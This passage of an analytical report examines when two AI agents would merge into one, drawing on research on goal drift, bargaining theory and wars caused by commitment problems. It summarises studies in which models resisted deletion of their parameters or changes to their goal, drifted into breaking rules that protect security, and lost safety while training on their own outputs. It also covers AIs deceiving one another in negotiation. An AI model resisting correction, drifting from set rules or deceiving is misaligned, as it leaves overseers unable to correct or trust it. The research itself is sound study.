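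If A visibly changes itself so that it cannot accept less than 59 of the 100 units, B does better to merge and take 41 than to refuse. If both agents make this change, their demands add up to 118 units and they do not merge. If A's tactic succeeds, the terms are bad for B from the start, without any later change. The merged agent's loyalty to those terms makes things worse for B, because it will preserve the distorted compromise as carefully as it would have preserved an honest one.

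Dai answered that the parties should try to establish each other's real goals and bargain over those, rather than over the goals they report or even the goals they currently have. They could use records of how each AI was trained, for instance, and Dai thought a superintelligent AI could probably guess the real goals well. Ngo was unconvinced, arguing that as agents become better at detecting deception, they also become better at deceiving. The parties could look at how an AI behaved when it was less intelligent, but he thought it would be hard to tell whether the AI had since changed sincerely or had learned to hide its aims. Another participant thought AIs might develop ways to reveal their internals to each other under agreed conditions, which would make skill at deception irrelevant.

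This dispute is about whether the agents can verify each other, and nobody has settled it. But misreporting, unlike drift, happens while both parties still exist and can investigate, demand better terms or leave.

### How stable a goal could be

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the strongest claims for lasting goals in Forethought's *AGI and lock-in* (2022). They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They specify that this is a claim about feasibility, not about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

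Their argument has three parts. Digital storage can preserve a detailed description of the values, or even a whole mind that can interpret them. AI systems can carry out the values faithfully. An institution with uncontested military and economic power can prevent others from disrupting it. They consider the first and third parts solid and are less sure of the second. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they have no arguments that identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

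Error correction cannot rule out value drift, because it only ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. An AI that acts in the world also has to learn. In humans, values seem to be spread over many heuristics and habits of thought, so learning can shift them. If the same is true of an AGI, its values could drift even if its computer made no errors.

Forethought's solution is to let individual systems drift but keep the institution stable. When a hard decision comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of an AI from its original state and tells it only what it needs to know. It can start several copies, present the facts to each in a different order and see whether they agree. Copies that have learned less supervise the AIs that work on long tasks and learn a lot. Where drift is random, a majority vote among many slightly different copies removes most of it. If some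 line of thought keeps causing trouble, the institution can forbid it, and in the extreme case it can halt philosophy or technological progress.

A merged agent could use all of these methods, but one of them would protect against drift by making renegotiation possible again. Archived copies of A and B would be the most natural judges of whether the merged agent still keeps to the compromise. But if it runs them to settle disputes, the original parties exist again, with their old goals and some power over the outcome.

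The report also directly challenges the argument for refusal. It speculates that people or institutions with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems enough power to enforce it. Being able to build AIs with chosen goals would thus solve commitment problems. This is close to Dai's original case for merging.

They add that an institution doesn't need to be perfectly stable at the start, because it can first make itself stable for a few decades and use that time to become more stable. At a constant risk of 1% per period, the limit was 22 periods. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves every period, the compromise has a 98% chance of surviving forever. Even if the risk starts at 10% and halves every period, the chance is about 81%, just above the 80% that A and B need. A and B can therefore accept a merged agent that is fairly unreliable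 at first if they are confident that it will keep becoming more stable.

These results depend on conditions that many mergers would not meet. The institution in the report dominates its surroundings and has the time and money for slow, expensive tests of its AIs. Two AIs that merge to compete with others could not easily halt their learning. A merger that produced Dai's singleton could come much closer to the report's conditions.

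### Goal drift in language-model agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well AI agents keep to a goal by placing language models in a simulated stock market as portfolio managers. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives first, set each agent's goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no order to switch. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each set-up.

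The drift score measured how much the share of its budget that an agent put into suitable stocks fell under the pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2, and the maximum was 1. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, agents meant to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 over 30 trading quarters, and agents meant to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only" goal removed most of the drift.

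In a harder version, the agents were told to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions, then return to the emissions goal itself. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 quarters, or over 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The agents failed more often by keeping unsuitable stocks than by buying new ones. A merged agent might fail similarly, by applying the compromise to new decisions but leaving A's old projects running.

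Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift scores fell, so the length of the text was not the main cause. Drift increased when they filled the record with examples of the agent giving nonsensical answers. This suggests that the agents were imitating their own earlier behavior, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

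Newer models drift much less in the same market. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, with GPT-4o mini for comparison. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps of pressure. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and could see its record, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In a second environment, where agents ranked emergency room patients, most models recovered after such a takeover, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

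This result bears on mergers because a merged agent would take over the records of both originals. If it is a language model and most of the records come from A, it may imitate A. In a similar test, the researchers had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions and observed it for 10 more. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, although Sonnet did switch when it could reason before answering. B would have reason to object to a merged agent that was just A with new instructions.

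Drift can also have a predictable direction. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule that favored one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and had them complete 12 programming tasks. The code comments included arguments for breaking the rule. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy, but seldom broke rules that protected them. GPT-5 mini went from never violating a rule that put efficiency first to violating it in every run by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1, however, drifted away from privacy. The study covered only three pairs of values, all related to safety, in small programs with ten runs per condition. Still, it suggests that the values a model already holds strongly can be used to partly predict which way it will drift. If those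 values are closer to A's goal than to B's, drift becomes capture, which B can anticipate.

The models in these drift experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the improvement since GPT-4o mini suggests that later ones may resist drift even better. Their goals came from prompts. Arike and colleagues say they did not study goals acquired in training, which are closer to what a merged agent would have. The agents chose between two simple goals over a few dozen steps, under more persistent pressure than they would usually face. The experiments make the first premise plausible for merged agents built like today's language models. They don't provide a probability for A or B to use in its calculation, and they provide very little evidence about an agent with an explicit utility function.

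Agents that keep training themselves are a closer model of a lasting merger. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured the safety of language models before and after they trained on data they had generated. Safety declined in every model tested this way, and the loss seemed to build up with each round. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that initially well-aligned models moved toward unaligned behavior when deviating brought higher rewards, and that this behavior spread between agents. Risk grew in these studies, whereas falling risk would make a long merger acceptable. However, the studies measured safe behavior rather than loyalty to a compromise, and the agents were not trying to preserve their goals. *SEABench* (2026) also criticizes earlier work on self-improving agents for relying on tests that miss how such changes develop over a long time.

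What an agent identifies with may affect whether it tries to preserve its goal. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues that expressed no wishes but in which the model identified "I" with its parameters, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They then asked the models to approve or reject various changes. Models that identified with their parameters rejected the deletion of those parameters 45 percentage points more often than before training. Those that identified with their goal rejected a new goal 8 points more often. Models that identified with their family defended the family, but they became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject any other change, including a change of goal.

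Hao and Ho also found that models with some of these self-conceptions tended to build a successor as a continuation of themselves when they had control over it. These were choices in written scenarios, and a model might act differently with real power. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a merged agent will protect the compromise because it protects itself. An agent that identified with its model family could take great care to continue the family and still give its successor different weights.

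## Changes of weight that both sides want in advance

Two agents may want the weights in their compromise to change, and may agree before they merge on a rule for changing them. Expecting such a change gives neither agent a reason to refuse the merger. The first premise of the argument for refusal, that the compromise may change, is therefore too broad.

### The case for fixed weights

The usual case for fixed weights rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If both sides hold the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. A policy here is a complete plan for what to do after every possible series of observations.

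To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The agents can randomize between any two policies, so every point on the line segment between two achievable points is also achievable. This makes the set of achievable points convex. We can therefore draw a straight line through any Pareto-optimal point that touches the set without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

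The theorem does not specify which weights to use. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* points out that a policy that serves one side and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. A and B would still have to find a point that gives each more than its outside option of 40.

Fixed weights also don't imply fixed shares. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of Annie and Bob, who will each own half of a stock of resources that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. Annie doesn't mind risk, but Bob has logarithmic utility. Both gain if Bob pays Annie 30 units when the stock is large and Annie pays Bob 8 when it is small. Annie's expected holding rises from 55 units to 66, and the guaranteed amount that Bob would value equally to his uncertain holding rises from 31.6 units to 35.5. Bob then has 35% of a large stock and 90% of a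 small one. A merged agent with fixed weights would make such transfers without any special rule, because a unit matters more to Bob when he has few of them, but someone who watched only the shares could mistake the transfers for capture.

### Betting on different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem requires shared beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, work out what happens without them. They show that a Pareto-optimal agent has to judge how well an action serves each side by that side's own beliefs. It also has to multiply each side's weight by the probability that this side gave in advance to what the agent has since observed. If A starts with weight w, then

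A's new weight = w × P_A / (w × P_A + (1 − w) × P_B),

where P_A and P_B are the probabilities that A and B gave to the observations, taking the agent's own actions as given. The division only makes the two weights add up to 1 again. When the two sides share all their beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal, so the weights stay where they are and Harsanyi's theorem follows.

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole one at 30 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the color, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Instead of splitting the cake evenly, they could agree that Alice gets all of it if it is red and Bob gets all of it if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 by her own beliefs, and Bob expects 27 by his, so both prefer this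 bet to the 20 they would get from an even split.

The formula leads to the same bet. Suppose the weights start out equal and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and Bob's becomes 0.1. The robot then chooses the option with the highest weighted value:

| Alice's weight | Alice gets everything | Each gets half | Bob gets everything | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
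| 0.1 (green cake) | 3 | 20 | 27 | Bob gets everything |
| 0.5 (before it sees the cake) | 15 | 20 | 15 | Each gets half |
| 0.9 (red cake) | 27 | 20 | 3 | Alice gets everything |

Giving Alice the whole cake is worth 30 times her weight, which exceeds 20 once her weight is above two thirds, so at 0.9 she gets everything. No fixed weight can do as well for both sides. A robot with fixed weights would treat red and green cakes alike unless two options tied. Critch and Russell check that even with a tie, at least one side would expect no more than 20.

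Whether the robot splits the cake depends on how much Alice and Bob disagree. If each were only 60% sure, a red cake would move Alice's weight to 0.6, and the robot would still cut the cake in half. Both would prefer this to betting the whole cake, which would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each.

Critch and Russell derive their rule from an imaginary coin that lands heads with probability w. If it lands heads, the world works the way A believes and only A's utility counts. If it lands tails, the world works the way B believes and only B's utility counts. The agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed, and A's current weight is the probability the agent now assigns to heads. An agent that does as well as possible in this imaginary setup is Pareto optimal for the real A and B.

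The coin example also shows why a merged agent would accept the change in weights, although agents normally protect their goals. An agent with Critch and Russell's rule keeps one goal throughout, and changing the weights is part of how it pursues that goal. It will protect the rule just as other agents protect their weights. A and B therefore have to build the rule into the merged agent from the start, because an agent with fixed weights would probably not adopt it later.

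Critch and Russell's rule would also remove the alien safe as a reason to refuse the merger. Dai's merged agent gave each of the safe's two proposed combinations only a 45% chance because Dai had specified that it would combine the two sides' prior beliefs linearly, as well as their utility functions. Under the rule, the merged agent could plan to try both combinations and give the contents to the side whose guess opens the safe. Each side would value this plan at 2.7 by its own beliefs, the same as staying separate.

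### What the bet is worth to A and B

Suppose A and B have logarithmic utility and equal weights, and disagree about some fact as strongly as Alice and Bob disagree about the cake. When the merged agent learns the answer, the side that was right gets 90 of the 100 units and the other gets 10. Each side expects to be right, so each values this merger as much as getting 72 units for certain. A merger with fixed weights would give each side 50. But the side that was wrong will end up with a quarter of what it could have had by staying apart. If they disagree equally strongly about three unrelated facts and A is right about all of them, the weights will be 729 to 1 in A's favor, and B will have about 0.14 units.

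The gain exists only in the agents' own estimates. There are 100 units whatever happens, so A and B cannot both be right to value their positions at 72. An onlooker who thought both answers equally likely would value each position at 30 units, less than the 40 each agent would have on its own. B's position is worth only about 12 units by A's probabilities.

It is also unclear how often capable AIs would disagree in the way the theorem requires. Critch and Russell assume that each side knows exactly what the other believes and still sees no reason to change its mind, an assumption they call critical. If Bob has made observations that Alice hasn't, she should treat his opinion as evidence before she bets against it. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests that she might accept a smaller weight in exchange for his information. Once two AIs have pooled what they know, they may disagree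 only slightly, and the weights would then hardly move. The same paper warns that the parties may misstate their beliefs or exaggerate their outside options to get better terms.

### Mergers by lottery

A fixed weighted sum also causes problems when both utilities are linear in the same resource. The edge of the achievable set is a straight line from 100 units for A to 100 units for B. Any weight other than 0.5 gives everything to one side, and at 0.5 every split has the same total, so the merged agent is indifferent between them. It might start with 50/50, but the slightest incentive could move it to any other split. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* proposes a small adjustment to the utility functions that would curve the line, so that the weights determine a single point.

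The agents could instead toss a coin and build an agent that serves only the winner. With a fair coin, each side expects 0.5 × 100 = 50 units, the same as from an even split. If one side has more bargaining power, they can use a weighted coin. If each side would get 40 units without a deal, both gain when A's chance of winning is between 40% and 60%. For Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, a lottery is much better than an equal division, because getting only half of the universe would be worth nothing to either.

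The coin toss has to determine which goal the new agent will have. Dai noted that standard decision theory doesn't allow an agent to value a 50/50 chance of two outcomes more highly than both outcomes. He inferred that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an "irrational" one, and that the definition of rationality may need to be wider. But if the toss happens before the new agent is created, that agent is an ordinary maximizer with a single goal. An agent that preferred the 50/50 chance to either outcome would have a reason to toss again as soon as it saw the result.

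If the two sides hold a lottery, the merged agent serves only the winner's goal, so it has no weights that could drift. Errors can still destroy that goal, and both sides will merge only if the chance of that is below 20%, the same limit as for a compromise.

An agent with logarithmic utility would reject the gamble. Forethought considers two great powers that each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or with 1. With logarithmic utility, each values that gamble the same as a certain 100 units, though they could agree to take 5,000 each. If A and B tossed a coin for 99 units and left 1 for the loser, each would value the gamble at about 10 units. They would much rather stay apart, which is worth as much to them as the 80/20 gamble.

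Two agents with different attitudes to risk can do better than a lottery. In *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, an online discussion, a coin toss decides whether a scientist launches a friendly AI or a paperclip maximizer. One participant argues that humans would rather have 40% of the universe for certain than a 50% chance of all of it, while the paperclip maximizer presumably doesn't mind risk. By the same reasoning, if A has logarithmic utility and B has linear utility, both would prefer a guaranteed split of 41 units for A and 59 for B to a fair toss for all 100.

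Linear agents may not need a coin. A critic of Ngo's pointed out that they could build an agent that gives everything to whichever side's goal turns out to need fewer resources per unit. If each side is equally likely to be favored, and the same resources produce 110 units for the favored goal, each side expects 55 units, and the weights never change. Ngo thought this would fail under realistic conditions. Each side would have a reason to misstate how many resources its goal needs, and an ally of A could offer a discount only on supplies used for A's goal, which would draw B's former resources to A as well.

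### Whether the loser can back out

Ngo's main objection to a coin toss is that the loser gets nothing by keeping to the deal, so it has a strong incentive to renege. Bob is in the same position once the robot has seen a red cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge that contracts which settle bets will help only if both parties are still willing to honor them afterwards.

Whether the merger goes through can depend on who holds the resources when the result becomes known. Suppose A and B toss the coin first and plan to transfer their resources afterwards. The loser would get nothing from the merger but can keep its 40 units by refusing, so it refuses. Both agents can foresee this, so an agreement to toss and then merge is worth no more to them than no agreement.

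If the two AIs transfer their resources before the coin toss, the loser has nothing left to withdraw. They could follow Dai's procedure and have the new machine toss the coin and adopt the winner's goal only after both original AIs have shut down, so that neither can object. They would need a coin that neither can rig. For instance, each could submit a secret number, and the machine could pick the winner by whether the sum is odd or even. The machine would also have to carry out the result faithfully, which the two AIs can check only if they can read its goal.

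With a bet about the world, the agents likewise have to complete the handover before they learn the answer. If Bob sees a red cake while he still controls his own resources, he won't merge on the agreed terms. Forethought's example of two great powers shows how much agents can lose by waiting, even when they agree on the odds. At even odds, a deal to share the 10,000 units creates a surplus of 9,800 units over what the powers' separate chances of winning are worth to them. Once one power has a 99% chance of winning, the surplus is only 879 units. If AIs wait, they may become better at making commitments, but they will also learn who is likely to win, and the likely winner will have less reason to share.

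Ngo's objection remains strong where the losing side survives. It would survive in most of the applications Critch and Russell have in mind, such as a family sharing domestic robots or two nations jointly deploying a powerful AI. A nation that lost the bet would still have an army and might try to seize the system or shut it down. Critch and Russell say that owners who keep some control after building the system will need separate, detailed modeling. Their theorem fits Dai's kind of merger better, provided neither side has hidden a copy of itself.

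### A test for agreed change

To tell an agreed change from instability, one can ask whether both sides would have written the rule for the change into the original deal. Alice and Bob would have included the rule about the cake, since each expected to gain from it. Two agents with linear utility would accept a clause that gives everything to the winner of a fair coin toss, but two with logarithmic utility would reject it. In the earlier example of renegotiation, A's faction came to run the shared infrastructure and raised its share to 70 units. If B had expected A to run the infrastructure, it would have rejected a clause rewarding whoever did, unless A had offered something in return. Neither side would have agreed to let copying errors change its goal.

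The test applies to the rule, not its result. Bob will regret the bet when he sees a red cake, but this doesn't show that he was wrong to make it. Forethought distinguishes this kind of regret from a real mistake, meaning a deal that was unwise even given what the person could have known at the time. It suggests that parties could agree to cancel a deal if a later AI model judges that it was such a mistake. That clause would be risky in a merger, because any faction or outside ally of the losing side would have a reason to claim a mistake, and whoever controlled the judge could reopen the compromise.

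A and B would also have to write the rule down in detail. If they let the merged agent apply any rule they would have accepted, it would have to guess which rules those were, and a biased agent could use its guess to justify capture. They would need to specify which observations count, too, because weights of 0.9 and 0.1 look the same whether the agent saw a red cake or A had tampered with its camera.

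When B decides whether to merge, it can then include agreed changes in the merger's value, using its own probabilities, and count only the other changes as a risk. Suppose again that B has logarithmic utility and fears that capture would leave it with 30 units. With fixed weights, B refuses if the chance of capture is above 44%. If the merger includes the bet that B values at 72 units, and capture is equally likely however the bet turns out, B refuses only if that chance is above 67%.

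## Why states and ruling coalitions forgo gains they cannot secure

Political scientists have long studied a problem much like A and B's. Two states in a dispute could avoid the losses of a war by settling, but one may refuse because it expects the other to demand better terms later. Political scientists have modeled when the fourth and fifth premises both hold, so that one side expects to lose more than it gains and the other cannot make up the difference. Economists have found similar refusals in ruling coalitions and in political reform.

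### Why rational states should settle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war is costly. Suppose states A and B dispute 100 units of value. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each 10 units. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 units from war, and both would prefer any peaceful division between 40/60 and 60/40. These are the same limits as in the merger example, but here the surplus is the 20 units that a war would waste. Fearon shows that such a range exists under very broad conditions, so an explanation of war has to identify what stops rational states from agreeing on a division within it.

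He finds two explanations convincing: private information that states have a reason to misrepresent, and commitment problems. He is less convinced by a third, that some things states fight over, such as a throne, can't be divided. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that these disputes are really commitment problems too. The states could hold a lottery instead of fighting, but the loser would have a reason to back out, as with the ten-sided die.

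Better information does not solve a commitment problem. Two AIs that could read each other's source code would have far less private information than states do, but they might see more clearly how their compromise would change. Powell points out that war can become more likely as states learn about each other. In the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler while they were unsure what would satisfy him. A few days before the war began, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

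### A shift in power over two periods

In a preventive war, a declining state attacks a rising one before the balance of power shifts further. A simple model has two periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. The declining side would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in the second. War reduces each side's payoff by c, and the winner takes every prize from then on. If the declining side fights in the first period, its expected payoff is 2 × p1 − c.

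If it does not fight, the rising side can give it at most the whole of the first prize. In the second period, the rising side could fight instead of paying, which would be worth (1 − p2) − c to it. It will not settle for less than that, so the declining side can hope for at most the rest of the second prize, p2 + c. It therefore fights if

2 × p1 − c > 1 + p2 + c.

Suppose p1 is 0.9 and c is 0.1, so fighting at once is worth 1.7 to the declining side. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.2, the best peace it can count on is worth 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, so it fights. If its chance will fall only to 0.7, the best peace is worth 1.8, so it can settle. Fighting and peace are worth the same if its chance will fall to 0.6.

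Even at 0.7, peace depends on how the two sides bargain later. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands in every period and leaves the other state just enough to keep it from fighting. In the two-period example, the other state would get only p2 − c in the second period.

| Chance of winning in the second period | Value of fighting at once | Best peace the rising side can credibly offer | Peace if the rising side dictates the later terms |
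|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Below 0.6, no way of bargaining can keep the peace. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the declining side settles only if it expects to keep enough bargaining power to get a share of what peace saves.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left after each side gets what it could secure on its own. In the example the surplus is 0.2, the two sides' combined cost of war. At first the rising side could secure 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 by force. If the other side's chance of winning falls to 0.2, the rising side can secure 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in the second period, an increase of 0.6, which is well above the surplus. If the chance falls only to 0.7, the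 increase is 0.1, which is less than the surplus.

The same rule applies to the merger. A can secure 40 units on its own, and the surplus is 20. If A's side could secure more than 60 after the merger, its position would have improved by more than the surplus, and B would be left with less than 40. A foreseen shift to 70/30 therefore prevents the merger, but a shift to 58/42 does not. Powell's condition already counts everything the rising side could credibly give the other side, so applying it tests the fourth and fifth premises at once.

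The speed of the shift matters because the side that will gain can compensate the other before it happens. Suppose the merged agent produces its 100 units evenly over ten periods, and both sides know that it will eventually favor A by 70 to 30. Before the shift, the agent could give B everything. If the shift comes after one period, B would get 10 + 9 × 3 = 37 units, so it refuses to merge. If the shift comes after two periods, B would get 20 + 8 × 3 = 44 units, so it merges, and A still gets 56.

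Patience makes such payments less effective, because a patient state gives more weight to the poor terms that follow. In the version of the model with endless periods, suppose a war destroys 20% of everything and both states care about the future almost as much as the present. The declining side then attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than about 25 percentage points. If each period instead counts only half as much as the one before, and the declining side starts with a 90% chance of winning, it attacks only if the fall is more than 60 points. In laboratory bargaining games, Tingley found that making later rounds matter more led to costly breakdowns. An AI that plans for thousands of years would be hard to win over with a few good periods at the start.

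Fearon stresses that the declining state need not expect an attack; it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Neither side has to be greedy or misunderstand the other. If the declining state could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to fight now. B does not have to expect A to cheat either, but it cannot make any threats once it has shut down.

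Fearon gives the example of 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for safety from attack. But once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have had to give way to a more aggressive Russian policy, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon doubts that this reasoning caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made Germany more willing to risk one.

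### Tests in the laboratory

Historical cases rarely separate one cause of war from another, so several researchers have turned to experiments. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) used laboratory games to isolate the effects of private information and of the commitment problem. The commitment problem made conflict much more frequent, and when power was shifting, private information made no significant difference to how often it occurred. Quek found these results consistent with Japan's decision-making on the eve of the Pacific War.

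In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found weaker effects in a game close to the two-period model. Students in Nanjing played 20 rounds with changing partners. In each of two stages, a rising player offered a declining player part of 10 tokens, and the declining player could accept or fight. If they fought, each lost 5 tokens and the winner got all 20 tokens from both stages. The declining player's chance of winning was 80% in the first stage and 30% in the second.

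The declining player could expect 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens from fighting immediately. The rising player had only 10 to offer in the first stage and no reason to offer anything in the second. Players who care only about their expected winnings should therefore always fight immediately, but the students did so in 56.6% of cases.

In a second version, the declining player's initial chance of winning was 70%, which lowered the expected value of fighting to 9 tokens. An offer of 9 or 10 should have prevented every early war, but the students still fought in 41.0% of cases. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens, 25.1% of declining players fought, compared with 46.8% in the original version.

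A third version restored the 80% chance but made the rising player's plan for the second stage binding. This reduced the rate of early wars to 44.3%. Even though rising players could now commit, in 42.2% of cases they promised less than the 11 tokens needed in total. Declining players fought 59.8% of the time in those cases, compared with 31.8% when the total was 11 or more.

When plans were not binding, the rising players' announcements about the second stage had no detectable effect. The declining players were right to ignore them, because the average second-stage offer to those who had not fought in the first stage was about half a token. Abbink and colleagues also found fewer preventive wars when players could exchange messages before a round or kept the same partner throughout. When a fight cost 9 tokens instead of 5, early wars almost disappeared if the first offer was the highest possible.

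These results support the direction of the theory, but not its sharp line between war and peace. The size of the shift and the ability to commit both mattered, yet many students settled when the theory predicted war and many fought when it predicted peace. Abbink and colleagues suggest that some declining players accepted 10 tokens because they preferred a sure amount to a gamble worth slightly more, or because a full first offer seemed fair. An agent that only compared expected values would have neither reason to accept, but we can't assume that every capable AI bargains that way.

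### When one side chooses the shift

In the two-period model, one side grows stronger whatever anyone does. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, writes that large and rapid shifts of this kind are rare, and that most come from a state's decision to invest in its military. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) shows that when shifts come from such decisions, peace prevails if everyone can see the investment decision, because a state does not start to arm if doing so would provoke a preventive war. War becomes possible when a state might arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its adversary may then attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

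In the earlier example, suppose the rising side can choose whether to invest, and investing would reduce the other side's chance of winning to 0.2. If the rising side invests openly, the other side attacks, and the rising side expects only 0.1. If it doesn't invest, it can get at least that much, and up to 0.3 if a settlement gives it everything that peace saves. If it could finish investing in secret, it could secure 0.7 in the second period alone. Its temptation to invest therefore depends on how well it can hide the investment.

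For a merger, this separates deliberate capture from drift. Suppose A could hide a device in the new machine that would later turn a 50/50 split into 70/30. If B can inspect everything, A has no reason to try, because B would find the device and refuse to merge, costing A the 10 units it stood to gain. If B cannot inspect everything, it refuses if it thinks a device is more than 50% likely. An honest A then also loses its 10 units, because it cannot prove that it hid nothing. Drift is more like economic growth in the war models. Nobody decides to cause it, so a threat to refuse cannot deter it.

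Debs and Monteiro's result that transparency keeps the peace also depends on the watching state still being able to attack when it sees the other arming. B has a comparable power before a merger, because it can walk away, but it loses that power once it merges.

States may also be unsure how large a future shift in power will be. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know about coming shifts and has them estimate these shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but the paper concludes that earlier models predict too many. The two-period example shows why an uncertain shift is less dangerous than a certain one. If the declining side's chance of winning may either fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.9, the best credible peace is worth 1.3 if it falls and 2.0 if it stays. Fighting at once is worth 1.7, so the declining side fights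 only if it thinks the fall is more than about 43% likely.

### Coalitions that nobody dares to form

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies ruling groups in which no court or constitution protects the members from one another. Any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest. Those who remain have more to share, but they can then expel one another by the same rule.

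Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5 and divide 100 units in proportion, so that they get 25, 33 and 42. Any two of them could expel the third. If the members with 3 and 4 expelled the one with 5, the member with 3 would get 43 units instead of 25, but only temporarily, because the member with 4 would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could expel the member with 3. In the other pairs, too, the stronger member could expel the weaker one. The weaker member of each pair foresees this and refuses to take part, so all three stay.

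Whether members expel someone depends on what would happen afterward. If all three members had equal power, two could safely expel the third, because neither would then hold more than half. Now suppose a fourth member with a power of 10 joins the original three, whose combined power is 12. The three can expel the newcomer, even though it is at least twice as strong as each of them, because together they outweigh it and they know their own group will be stable once it is gone. Allying with the newcomer would be dangerous for any one or two of them, since it would outweigh them.

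In the original group, the weaker partner turns down a short-lived gain because it cannot hold its ally to the deal. A reliable merger would remove this obstacle. The members with powers of 3 and 4 could become a single agent with a power of 7, expel the member with 5, and divide the 100 units as 43 and 57, giving both much more than before. The strongest member was safe only because the other two could not commit to each other, so an ability to merge can hurt whoever is left out. If the two allies survived as factions inside the merged agent, the stronger could still turn on the weaker, and the weaker would again have reason to refuse.

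Factions can also block a deal while the two sides are still separate. Powell describes a state whose ruling faction is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles. The faction may choose war even when peace would be better for the state as a whole, because its rivals cannot promise to give it the same share after it loses power.

Suppose B has two internal parts, and the part in charge receives 80% of whatever B gets. If B stays separate, it gets 40 units and its leading part has a 90% chance of remaining in charge, so that part expects 40 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 29.6 units. Suppose a merger would give B's side 50 units but cut that chance to 50%. The leading part would then expect only 50 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 25 units, so it would refuse, although B as a whole would gain 10. It would agree if B's side received at least 59.2 units. At 59.2, A would still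 gain slightly, because it gains from any deal that leaves it more than 40 units. If the chance of staying in charge fell to 40%, the leading part would need about 67 units for B's side, and no deal would be possible. The leading part can refuse even if neither part expects the compromise between A and B to change.

### Reforms refused for fear of further reforms

In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin extend this reasoning to choices that determine who will make the next choice. In their example, an elite rules an absolute monarchy but would prefer a constitutional monarchy, in which the middle class has more security and invests more. But a constitution would give the middle class the power to move to full democracy, which the middle class likes best and the elite likes least. A patient elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy,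 even though both groups would prefer a constitutional monarchy that lasted.

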